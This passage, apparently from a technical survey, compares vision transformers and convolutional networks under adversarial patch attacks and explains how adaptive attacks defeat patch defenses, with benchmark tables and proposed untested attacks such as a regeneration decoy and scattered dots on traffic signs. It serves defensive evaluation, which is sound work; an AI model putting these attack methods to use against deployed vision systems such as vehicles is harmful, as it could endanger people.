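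Other recent work on certifying detectors concerns small changes to the whole image. *LipSSD* describes median smoothing, which guarantees box coordinates and labels as long as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes stays within a limit. A patch covering 1% of a 416×416 colour image can change the image by up to 72 on this measure, far more than a faint perturbation would.

Formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly, does not yet work for large detectors, according to *LipSSD*. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a detection task based on YOLOv2, but the network was much smaller and the images were only 52×52 pixels. The verification tools had to prove that the network would still detect the object with at least one box under bounded changes to the image.

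## Choosing between vision transformers and convolutional networks

Many defenses work with either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, so a defender often has to choose between them. Studies disagree about which type withstands patches better, largely because they trained and attacked the models differently. For certified defenses, the choice also depends on how well the model recognises objects with part of the image hidden.

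### How each network combines information

A convolutional layer computes each new feature from a small neighbourhood, often 3×3 positions, and uses the same weights everywhere. A patch's influence therefore spreads a little further with every layer. After ten such layers, a feature depends on an area of 21×21 positions.

In the standard vision transformer, each of the 196 tokens represents a 16-pixel square of the image, and an extra class token collects the evidence for the label. In each attention layer, every token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The score that token i gives token j is

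s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j and d is the length of these vectors. The layer turns these scores into attention weights and gives token i the weighted sum of the values. Even the first layer can carry information across the whole image, and the weights depend on the image's content.

If part of the image is missing, a vision transformer can give it little weight and use the rest. But an attacker who controls one token can try to draw the attention of all the others. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that this is easier when the queries lie close together and far from the keys.

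Suppose three queries are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0), and all the keys are (−1, 0). Ignoring the division by √d, each key's scores are −3, −3 and −2. If the patch changes its key to (1, 0), its scores become 3, 3 and 2. With 196 tokens, this change gives the patch 67% of the attention from the first two queries and 22% from the third.

### Early evidence in favour of transformers

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random squares of ImageNet photographs. With half the squares missing, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of nearly the same size, classified 0.1% correctly. The transformers also did better against universal patches of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced.

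The occlusion test suited the transformers because the black squares lined up with the grid they divide images into, leaving every token either intact or blank. The DeiT models had also been trained on heavily altered images, while the paper lists its ResNet-50 as trained without such augmentation.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) measured how training affects robustness to patches in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. They compared a transformer, DeiT-S, with a convolutional network of similar size, ResNet-50. Their clean accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. Against four textured patches covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. When they trained ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's augmentations, CutMix (which pastes part of one training image into another) and RandAug (which applies random distortions), its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, higher than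 that of DeiT-S.

The attack took its textures from a fixed dictionary, however. An attacker who can set every pixel freely might produce a different ranking.

### Natural damage and adversarial patches

For *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S and tested the two models on images that both had classified correctly. When they applied natural corruptions such as noise and blur to 96 of each image's 196 squares, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%.

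Adversarial patches reversed the ranking, fooling the vision transformer more often than the convolutional network. A single 16×16 patch, which covers 0.5% of the image, fooled DeiT-S 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6%. Two patches raised the rates to 95.4% and 59.3%. The smaller DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 showed the same reversal.

Further tests suggest that attention, rather than the division into squares, causes this vulnerability. Mixer-MLP uses the same squares without attention, and a patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small windows, were about as robust as convolutional networks. A defender therefore needs to know what kind of attention a transformer uses.

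The convolutional networks were most vulnerable to patches at the centre of the image, even when the object was in a corner, while DeiT was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed. A test with the patch in a corner therefore favours the convolutional network.

### Alignment with the token grid

In these tests, each patch exactly filled one token's square. When Gu and colleagues shifted finished patches by one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-S only about 0.3% of the time. Shifting them by 16 pixels, onto the next square, raised the rate to about 8%. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) calls the need for precise alignment a significant obstacle to real-world attacks, since a camera rarely lines up a patch with the grid.

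The shift test exaggerates the protection, because patches made for one image and one position are fragile on convolutional networks too. On ResNet-50, the one-pixel shift reduced the attack's success rate to 0.06%. When the attacker placed the patch at a random position before optimizing it, the success rate on DeiT-S was 47.9%, still higher than on ResNet-50.

Misalignment also matters less for larger patches. Wherever an upright square patch p pixels wide lands, it completely covers at least

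⌊(p − 15) / 16⌋

token squares in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding down. A 31-pixel patch, just under 2% of a 224×224 image, always covers at least one. The 40-centimetre print from the earlier example, 51 pixels wide after the image is shrunk, covers at least four in total. The attacker still has to optimize the pattern for different offsets, but a defender should not count on misalignment to stop a print of this size.

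### Attacks aimed at attention

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, use attention to choose the patch's position and guide its optimization:

1. Run the clean image and add up the attention that each token receives in the fifth layer.
2. Place a 16×16 patch over the token with the highest total.
3. Optimize the pixels to raise both the classification loss and the attention paid to the patch.
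4. Where the two goals conflict, remove the part of the attention gradient that would lower the classification loss.

A test on 2,500 ImageNet photographs used attention only to choose the patch's position. Accuracy fell to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50, for which a saliency map determined the position. The larger DeiT-B and ResNet-152 had nearly the same accuracy, at 22.12% and 22.64%. Adding the attention goal lowered DeiT-B's accuracy further, to 18.95%. Without the fourth step, the added goal weakened the attack so much that accuracy was 63.46%.

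The ranking also depended on how far the pixels could change. DeiT-S scored 66.8% and ResNet-50 scored 51.2% when pixels could change by at most 8 colour steps out of 255, but they scored 14.5% and 24.6% when the limit was 128 steps. The results at 128 steps are more relevant to printed patches, whose colours need not resemble the scene.

Gu and colleagues found the opposite for faint changes. With a limit of 8 steps, their patch fooled DeiT-tiny 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 2.9% of the time. Fu and colleagues used existing models without matching how they were trained, and the two teams chose patch positions differently. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

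Lovisotto and colleagues explain why ordinary attacks make little use of attention. When a few tokens already receive nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights. In the models they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore works on the scores before the layer converts them into weights. For one attention calculation, it maximizes

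L = (1/n) Σ s_ip

where p is the patch's token and the sum runs over all n tokens i. A variant targets only the score from the class token. The attack combines this goal across layers in a way that favours those it can mislead most.

The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16×16 patch in the top-left corner. The last column gives the results for the ordinary loss plus the class-token variant.

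| Model | Clean | Ordinary loss | Attention loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The patch's corner position probably makes ResNet-50 look stronger than it is, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depended on the optimizer. Adding momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, lowered ViT-B's accuracy under the ordinary loss from 13.5% to 3.1%.

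### Which differences remain after matching

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) tests an attack that searches for the best patch position. The attack briefly optimizes a 16×16 patch at 365 positions, some aligned with the token grid and others centred where four grid squares meet. It then continues optimizing at the most promising fifth of each type. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. The same optimization method lowered DeiT-B's accuracy with a corner patch from 13.1% to 0%.

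The choice between vision transformers and convolutional networks therefore matters little for undefended classifiers when a white-box attacker can choose where to place the patch. The earlier gaps mostly reflect how easily a more limited attack succeeds. In the matched comparison by Gu and colleagues, for example, a successful attack took an average of 294 steps on DeiT-S and 455 on ResNet-50.

After adversarial training on faint changes, models still differed in how well they withstood patches, but the difference did not consistently follow model type. In tests by Croce and Hein, the transformer DeiT-S scored 21.4% under the patch attack, while two versions of the convolutional ResNet-50 scored 14.5% and 16.3%. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, scored 21.9%.

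Training can matter as much as architecture. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same basic structure, yet their results in the table differ widely. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four ViT-B/16 models that had different initial training and were then adapted to recognise people. The patches made the models miss between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people. The model trained on the large ImageNet-21k collection did best, while the newer DINOv3 missed 65.2%. The patches took up 30% to 60% of the image, so they may have hidden some people simply by covering them. DINOv3 also missed about 31% of people in a test without patches. The study included no convolutional classifier.

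Transformers have an advantage when the attacker makes patches using other models. Kumar and Agarwal tested ten patches made against three older convolutional networks. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50, but only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny. This protection could disappear if the attacker also uses a transformer to make the patches.

### Transformer-based detectors

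The detector DETR uses a convolutional network to extract features and a transformer to find objects among them. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch near the top-left corner of 100 COCO photographs, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image, and tried to keep DETR from detecting objects elsewhere in the image. With a ResNet-101, DETR's mean AP fell from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary loss and to 2.1 with the attention loss added. With a ResNet-50, it fell from 53.0 to 34.9 and 21.0, respectively.

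These attacks differed only in their loss, so the results are strong evidence that a distant patch can hide objects by drawing attention. The experiment did not include a convolutional detector, so the results do not show whether one would have done better.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tested 11 detectors, ten convolutional and one transformer-based. The transformer-based detector, Deformable DETR, had the lowest undefended AP, at 4.56. The convolutional detectors ranged from 14.66 for CenterNet to 65.14 for YOLOv7, a spread about five times the gap between Deformable DETR and CenterNet.

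The detectors also differ in size, training and how they propose boxes. Zheng and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each one, which may have worked better on some than on others. The Attention-Fool result does not necessarily explain the low score, because Deformable DETR attends to a few sampled points instead of the whole image. Another transformer-based detector, DN-DETR, had a similarly low AP of 2.4 in the earlier PBCAT tests, but they did not isolate architecture either. A fairer test would change only the transformer part and keep the feature extractor, training data and attack effort the same.

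Adding a defense can also change the ranking. With NutNet, Deformable DETR's AP rose to 66.6, while YOLOv7's fell slightly to 63.7. These patches were not designed to evade NutNet, but the result shows why a defender should test the detector and the defense together.

### Certified accuracy with different networks

Transformers have a clearer advantage as the base for a masking defense such as PatchCleanser. A patch under a mask cannot attract attention, so the classifier mainly has to recognise a partly hidden object. Transformers did this well in the occlusion tests.

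Lyu and colleagues list PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet with three networks, all trained with Cutout. ResMLP, like Mixer-MLP, divides the image into squares but does not use attention.

| Network | Clean accuracy without defense | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |
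| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

Against 2% patches, the transformer's lead over ResNet is 9.1 points, much larger than its 2.5-point lead in clean accuracy. Size may explain part of this, since ViT-B has about 86 million weights and ResNet-50 about 25 million, according to Bai and colleagues. ResMLP certified slightly more images than ResNet against the two larger patch sizes despite its lower clean accuracy, so clean accuracy alone does not determine the ranking.

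The masks have to remove the patch before the first ordinary attention layer, because after that layer every token may contain information from the patch. PatchCURE, which masks internal features, therefore cannot use ordinary attention in its early layers.

Better training for masked images narrows the transformer's lead. In the earlier results from Saha and colleagues, switching from Cutout to Greedy Cutout reduced the lead over ResNet from 6.0 to 1.7 points against 1% patches and from 7.2 to 5.7 points against 3% patches. A defender who prefers a convolutional network for its speed or size should therefore train it with Greedy Cutout before comparing its certified accuracy with a transformer's.

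## Attacking the defense: how adaptive attacks are built and what they broke

Digital watermarking and Local Gradient Smoothing worked well until attackers took them into account. Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke both in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They first ran an ordinary gradient attack and largely reproduced the accuracy the defenses' designers had reported. They then repeated the attack with each defense included in the gradient calculation. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

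| Patch width | Local Gradient Smoothing, ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Digital watermarking, ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The patches appeared only in the corners of the image, so an attacker with a free choice of position might do even more damage.

Naseer and colleagues had reported that Local Gradient Smoothing withstood one kind of adaptive attack. It also looked robust in a later test in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023), losing only about seven percentage points under an adaptive attack on traffic signs. The images and the classifier differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but an evaluator who saw only the later test would have wrongly concluded that the defense was robust. A failed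 attack may only have been a poor one, so it can't rule out a weakness that a single successful attack would prove.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

An adaptive attack optimizes the patch against the output of the complete defended system:

min over δ of E[ L(f(D(A(δ, x, t), r))) ]

Here A pastes the patch δ into image x with position, size and lighting t. D is the defense, r stands for any random numbers it uses, and f is the protected model. The loss L is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants, and E averages over x, t and r.

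The ordinary procedure for making a patch would be enough if every part of D were smooth, but many defenses contain a step with no useful gradient. For example, a patch finder may mask every pixel whose patch probability exceeds 0.5. Lowering a pixel's probability from 0.60 to 0.59 leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker cannot tell that the change was in the right direction.

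The usual solution is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), which describes a software library of attacks, explains that BPDA runs the real defense to get the output but uses the derivative of a smoother function to compute the gradient.

For the yes-or-no mask, a natural substitute is the sigmoid curve

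s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(z − 0.5)))

where z is the pixel's patch probability and k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 10, the slope is 1.97 at a probability of 0.60 but only 0.07 at 0.99. If the patch finder is very confident, the attack therefore receives almost no signal. With k = 2, the slope at 0.99 is 0.40. An evaluator should try several values of k, because a poor choice can make the defense look robust.

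The simplest substitute treats the defense as if it left the image unchanged. Chiang and colleagues used this to attack the digital watermarking defense. Against Local Gradient Smoothing, they computed gradients through the step that darkens pixels, which gave enough information even though the thresholds had no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues attacked their own defense, PatchZero, by approximating its mask with a sigmoid. They argue that the attack used to test Segment and Complete was weaker because it treated the yes-or-no step as if it left the image unchanged.

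### Averaging over randomness

Some defenses draw random numbers each time they run, so the same patch can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A gradient from a single run mostly reflects that run's random numbers.

Suppose a defense is random, and the gradient for one patch pixel varies across its random draws, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives a gradient with the wrong sign 46% of the time. The average of 100 draws has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and the average of 500 draws about 1% of the time. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) used 500 draws in an adaptive test of its own random defense.

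Later evaluations found the diffusion defense DiffPure much weaker than first reported. Its designers reported 71.29% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but a later evaluation measured 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% by computing the full gradient through the denoising process, averaging over many random draws and running more attack steps. These attacks made faint changes to the whole image, so the figures do not apply directly to patches.

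Standard attack software may also be a poor choice for testing defenses that use randomness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, succeeded less often against diffusion defenses than a simple gradient attack that averaged over the defense's randomness. The paper also describes a way to estimate gradients with less computation, using fewer denoising steps than the defense itself uses.

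Long chains of denoising steps can make gradients vanish or explode. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) addressed this by adding a loss at intermediate steps. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by over 20% more than earlier adaptive attacks did, and on ImageNet by over 10% more.

A randomized defense also gives a patch many chances in a video. If the defense stops the patch in 90% of frames and the outcomes are independent, the patch has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of succeeding at least once in 30 frames. This matters most when a single false detection could trigger an action, such as braking.

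### Evading the patch finder

When gradients through the full defense are too expensive or unreliable, the attacker can add a term for avoiding detection:

L = L_attack + α·L_evade

L_evade is low when the defense does not detect the patch, and α sets its weight. Zheng and colleagues used the patch detector's output for this term when they attacked Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard. They rewarded smooth patches instead when they attacked Local Gradient Smoothing.

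If α is too low, the defense removes the patch, and if it is too high, the optimizer produces an inconspicuous patch that does little harm. The evaluator therefore has to try many values and keep the patch that does the most damage to the defended system.

PAD sometimes masks people by mistake, so instead of evading it, an attacker could optimize a pattern that provokes this mistake. A test that measures only whether the defense finds the patch would miss this attack, because a mask covering both the patch and the person would count as a successful detection.

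### Attacks without gradients

An attacker can estimate a gradient by making small random changes to the patch and recording how the model's scores respond. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a common method, can use the formula

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [L(δ + σuᵢ) − L(δ − σuᵢ)]

where each of the n random patterns uᵢ is added to the patch and subtracted from it, and σ sets the size of the change. Each estimate takes 2n runs of the defended system. It does not matter whether the defense contains yes-or-no steps, as long as the final scores change.

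In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) combined this method with patches prepared on a substitute model. With at most 12,000 runs per image, the attack changed the label of 89% to 97% of images on five undefended classifiers. PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, also uses only scores. It suppressed detection in 89.7% of cases on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

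Patches made against other systems are also a useful test of a defense. Zhang and colleagues printed clothes optimized against an undefended detector, and these beat Local Gradient Smoothing in 28% of frames. Clothes optimized against an adversarially trained detector beat it in 79%, although nobody had adapted them to Local Gradient Smoothing. An evaluator who transfers patches only from undefended models may therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

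### Checking the attack

A high score under attack means little if the attack was broken. These checks can reveal problems before anyone trusts the result:

- **Reproduce the published result.** The evaluator should first run the ordinary attack and confirm that the defense performs as reported.
- **Compare adaptive and ordinary patches on the defended system.** The attacker can always use the ordinary patch, so an adaptive attack that does less damage has failed as a test.
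- **Increase the number of steps and random draws.** The evaluator should continue until accuracy stops falling, and also try several starting patterns.
- **Enlarge the patch.** Dutta and Zhang's attack on an undefended transformer succeeded for 72.2% of images with patches covering 2% of the area and 99.4% at 14%. If a patch covering nearly the whole image still fails often, the attack probably has a fault.
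- **Compare attacks with and without gradients.** The attack that uses gradients has more information, so it should do at least as well.
- **Check the limits on pixel values.** A patch attacker can set any displayable colour, and the attack should have the same freedom.

When gradient-free attacks outperform gradient-based ones, that is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which harmful patches exist but the system's gradients don't lead the attacker to them. The patches remain dangerous because another attacker may find them with a different method.

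Testing a defense against larger patches requires adaptive patches. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the patch used against Feature Norm Clipping, AP stayed above 60 with ordinary patches, and the weakness appeared only with adaptive ones.

PatchZero's results show why the last check matters. The classifier scored 55.5% under an adaptive attack with unrestricted pixels, but 70.0% under an adaptive version of AutoPGD, which is usually a stronger attack. Xu and colleagues had limited AutoPGD's changes to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the higher score was measured against a weaker attacker.

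### How to read DisPatch's adaptive test

DisPatch regenerates an image with a diffusion model and keeps the new pixels wherever the image changed most. Ma and colleagues tested it against an attack with an added evasion term, the average difference between the patch and its regenerated version. The attack minimizes this difference because DisPatch is less likely to replace a patch that changes little during regeneration.

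The table shows mean AP for YOLOv3 on pictures of people. Without a patch, the undefended detector scored 91.0.

| Weight α | Ordinary patch type, no defense | DisPatch | Naturalistic patch, no defense | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not adaptive) | 49.8 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 86.8 |

The scores with DisPatch are high, but the results without a defense show that the added term weakened the patches. At α = 0.5, the undefended detector scored 76.1. The patch lowered the detector's score by 14.9 points, compared with 41.2 originally, so it had lost almost two-thirds of its effect even without DisPatch.

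The adaptive patches in this test also did worse against DisPatch than ordinary patches, which ignore the defense. All six adaptive results are higher than the corresponding result at α = 0.

Ma and colleagues conclude that fooling the detector and surviving regeneration are conflicting goals. They found that the gradients of the two loss terms pointed in largely opposite directions and that neither loss settled after 5,000 steps. This is evidence of a conflict for the loss they used, but it does not rule out a patch that achieves both goals, especially since they tried no weight between 0 and 0.5.

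A stronger test would compute the detection loss on DisPatch's output. As described, the original attack computes its loss on the unprocessed image, but the attacker only needs to fool the detector on the processed one. DisPatch uses five denoising steps per pass, so computing gradients through them should be feasible. A sigmoid could replace the hard threshold that separates pixels that changed a lot from those that changed little.

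The attacker could also try a decoy, a small area that changes enormously during regeneration. DisPatch always divides the pixels into two groups, so the decoy might form the high-change group by itself. Suppose most of the image changes by 0.05, the harmful part of the patch by 0.3 and a decoy of the same area by 1.0. If the patch is small, the best two-way split puts the harmful part with the background, and DisPatch leaves it in place. Nobody has shown that such a patch works, but a thorough test would include it.

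### Patches that blend into the image

Most patch finders expect a patch to stand out. Dutta and Zhang designed their attack, IAP, to avoid this:

1. Find a location that strongly influences the classifier but where people are unlikely to notice changes, such as a detailed texture.
2. Start with the original pixels at that location instead of random colours.
3. Optimize them towards the wrong label, with a penalty for visible changes.
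4. Change each pixel's brightness while keeping its basic colour.
5. Stop when the classifier has 90% confidence in the wrong label or after 1,000 steps.

In one study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of cases. For another attack that limited each colour change to 16 steps out of 255, the figure was 94.5%.

Dutta and Zhang made the patches for an undefended ResNet-50 and then applied six defenses. An attempt counted as a success if the classifier still returned "toaster" after the defense had processed the image. Against Segment and Complete, IAP succeeded in every attempt, compared with 11.6% for the best of four earlier attacks.

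This attack was not fully adaptive, because the optimization did not include the defenses. An attacker who included them could do at least as well. But each patch covered 14% of the image and was made for a single digital photograph. In a separate test on only five kinds of object, printed patches that started from a sticker design fooled undefended classifiers 70% of the time.

### The record so far

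The table lists the main tests of empirical defenses against informed attackers, along with attacks that succeeded without knowledge of the defense. Accuracy and AP measure what the defended system still gets right, and success rates measure how often the attacks work. Zheng and colleagues plotted their adaptive results without listing the scores, so the table gives their description of the results instead.

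| Defense | Tested by | What the attack used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital watermarking | Chiang and colleagues | The whole pipeline | 13% accuracy, down from 56% |
| Digital watermarking | Dutta and Zhang | The classifier only | 89.8% success |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Chiang and colleagues | The whole pipeline | 14% accuracy, down from 78% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Zheng and colleagues | A reward for smooth patches | More easily bypassed than Jedi and Z-Mask |
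| Segment and Complete | Dutta and Zhang | The classifier only | 100% success |
| Segment and Complete | Zheng and colleagues | The designers' own adaptive attack | Easily bypassed |
| PatchZero | Xu and colleagues, its designers | The whole pipeline | 55.5% accuracy, down from 75.6% |
| NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO | Zheng and colleagues | The patch detector's output in the loss | More vulnerable than PAD |
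| Jedi | Dutta and Zhang | The classifier only | 78.6% success |
| Jedi | Zhang and colleagues | Printed clothes made against other versions of the detector | 87.5% success |
| Jedi and Z-Mask | Zheng and colleagues | The designers' own adaptive attacks | Attacks ineffective |
| Feature Norm Clipping | Zhang and colleagues | Printed clothes made against the defended detector | 99.2% success |
| Training on faint changes | Zhang and colleagues | Printed clothes made against the defended detector | 76.6% success |
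| Jujutsu | Dutta and Zhang | The classifier only | 99.8% success |
| DIFFender | Dutta and Zhang | The classifier only | 99.8% success |
| DIFFender | Zheng and colleagues | The designers' own adaptive attack | Less affected than NutNet |
| NutNet | Zheng and colleagues | The designers' own adaptive attack | More affected than DIFFender |
| DiffPAD | Dutta and Zhang | The classifier only | 98.6% success |
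| PAD | Zheng and colleagues | A patch matched to its surroundings | Largely unaffected |
| DisPatch | Ma and colleagues, its designers | The original loss plus an evasion term | AP of 90.4 to 90.8, compared with 90.3 for the ordinary patch |

The best results come from the weakest tests. Jedi, Z-Mask and DIFFender did well against attacks their own designers devised, and DisPatch did well in a test that weakened the patch. Jedi and DIFFender later did badly against patches that were not tailored to them. The table lists no comparable outside attack on Z-Mask or PAD, so their good results remain largely unchallenged.

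Jedi's results also show the limits of digital tests. In simulation, Jedi had the highest AP (17.2) of nine defenses against the jointly optimized clothes of Zhang and colleagues, but it ranked fifth against the printed clothes.

### Are complex or random defenses more robust?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses with complex or random models are relatively robust to adaptive attacks. Their examples are PAD, whose use of Segment Anything makes its gradients difficult to optimize, and DIFFender, whose diffusion model introduces randomness. They also consider Jedi and Z-Mask relatively robust, because a patch that suppresses the signs these two defenses detect tends to become less effective.

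The argument about complexity conflicts with the main lesson of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Defenses can appear robust because their gradients are hard to compute, and they often fail once an attacker finds a good approximation. Hard-to-compute gradients make an attack more difficult, but they don't rule out the existence of a harmful patch.

The evidence against DIFFender is already fairly strong. IAP bypassed it in 99.8% of attempts without using gradients through the diffusion model, so the randomness that hinders adaptive attacks gave almost no protection. Even an earlier attack with limited colour changes succeeded 95.7% of the time. These tests used a classifier and large digital patches, so DIFFender could still do better with a person detector and a printed patch.

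Zheng and colleagues tested PAD without optimizing the patch through Segment Anything, because they considered its gradients unusable. They instead made the patch consistent with its surroundings, which targets the two signs that PAD looks for. PAD's result depends on this attack, which is reasonable but may not be the strongest. Segment Anything is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through much of it and use BPDA for the remaining steps.

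An attack on PAD might not need those gradients, because Segment Anything only outlines the regions and PAD's heat maps decide which ones to remove. An attacker could use smooth approximations of the mutual-information and recompression calculations, and update the outlines only occasionally. A direct test would use this method to optimize the detector's error on PAD's final image, then compare the result with a score-only attack and with patches made against other defended systems. PAD may appear robust partly because testing it takes so long. It needs about 30 seconds per image, so 12,000 runs would take about 100 hours on one machine.

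DIFFender requires a different test, in which the evaluator first fixes the random noise and checks whether an attack succeeds. If it does, the evaluator should average over more and more noise draws to see whether a single patch works against most of them. The attack can focus on the stage that locates the patch, since DIFFender leaves the image alone when it finds no patch. Gradients through that stage also take much less compute than gradients through the full restoration.

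If accuracy falls steadily as the attacker uses more draws, the randomness was mainly hiding a weakness. The case for real robustness is stronger if accuracy levels off and neither score-only attacks nor transferred patches lower it further. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.83% under the strongest attack described above, so its protection did not come entirely from difficult gradients.

### What adaptive attacks cannot do to a certificate

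A valid certificate covers every possible pattern inside the patch, so an attacker cannot break it with more optimization steps, a better optimizer or full knowledge of the defense. If an attack within the threat model succeeds on a certified image, the proof or the code contains an error.

Xiang and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only some images. Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, but an attacker can often choose the scene. Someone who wants a vehicle to misread a sign can look for a sign, viewing angle or background for which the certificate fails, then run an ordinary adaptive attack there.

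An attacker can also violate the proof's assumptions. Zhou and colleagues assume that every pixel outside one square region stays the same. This may not hold exactly in real camera images, because a shiny print can cast light on nearby surfaces, and blur or image compression can spread the patch's influence a few pixels beyond its edge. A defender can allow for small effects by certifying a somewhat larger patch.

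Cropping can violate the certificate's assumptions more seriously. If a detector finds a sign and passes a crop of it to a certified classifier, a patch might shift the detector's box slightly, which could change every pixel in the crop even though the patch covers only a small part of it. The classifier's certificate does not cover this attack, so the defender also needs to test or certify the detector.

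Certificates issued on incoming images can also mislead. An attacker could scatter small dots over a 50 km/h sign so that a classifier outputs "100" whichever part of the image a mask covers. A defense that certifies a prediction when all masked predictions agree would then certify "100". Its certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch, and the scattered dots violate that assumption.

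*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed the same problem for changes to the whole image. Its attack made large but visually subtle changes that led certified classifiers to return a wrong label with a strong certificate. The certificates were still mathematically valid, because they guaranteed only that small further changes would not alter the label.

An attacker who cannot change a certified answer may still be able to stop the system from certifying it. When an operator uses PatchCleanser to certify incoming images, any patch that fools the underlying classifier prevents certification. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes another method, in which the attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger makes certification fail. Either method can disrupt a system that stops or calls a person whenever it lacks a certificate. The operator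 therefore has to test the classifier and also test the fallback under repeated attack.

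## Comparing defenses: common tests, clean accuracy and running time

Researchers who introduce a defense choose their own patches, detectors and settings, so their scores are rarely comparable. In a 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defenses, nine empirical and two certified, under common conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each patch into 1,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every person in the image carries the patch.

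The table shows AP for people under hiding attacks that target the detector but not the defense. The lowest AP is the worst result across all combinations of attack and detector.

| Defense | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88 | 20.62 |
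| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |
| None | 30.74 | – |

The top three are within 0.6 points of each other, and their order depends on the detector. NAPGuard had the highest mean on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. NutNet's clearest advantage is in its worst case, which is almost nine points better than NAPGuard's. For every defense except PAD, the worst case was on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector.

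The choice of attacks also affects the ranking. Eight attack methods produced 88 of the 94 patches, and three of those eight are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch. A defense that does well against T-SEA therefore gets a higher mean. On YOLOv2, for example, NAPGuard scored 72.9 against T-SEA but 47.5 against TC-EGA.

Zheng and colleagues tested a modified version of Local Gradient Smoothing. They replaced its darkening step with the plain fill they used for other defenses, because darkening does too little against smooth patches. The original may score lower.

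The comparison also included an appearing attack, which used one patch that makes YOLOv2 report a person. PAD and NutNet removed all the false detections on six detectors, and NAPGuard left the AP for false detections at 1.04 or lower. With Adversarial YOLO, this AP barely changed on YOLOv2, from 35.43 to 35.13, and rose on the other five detectors, because the defense often labelled the patch itself as a person.

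### Why accurate masks did not guarantee a good defense

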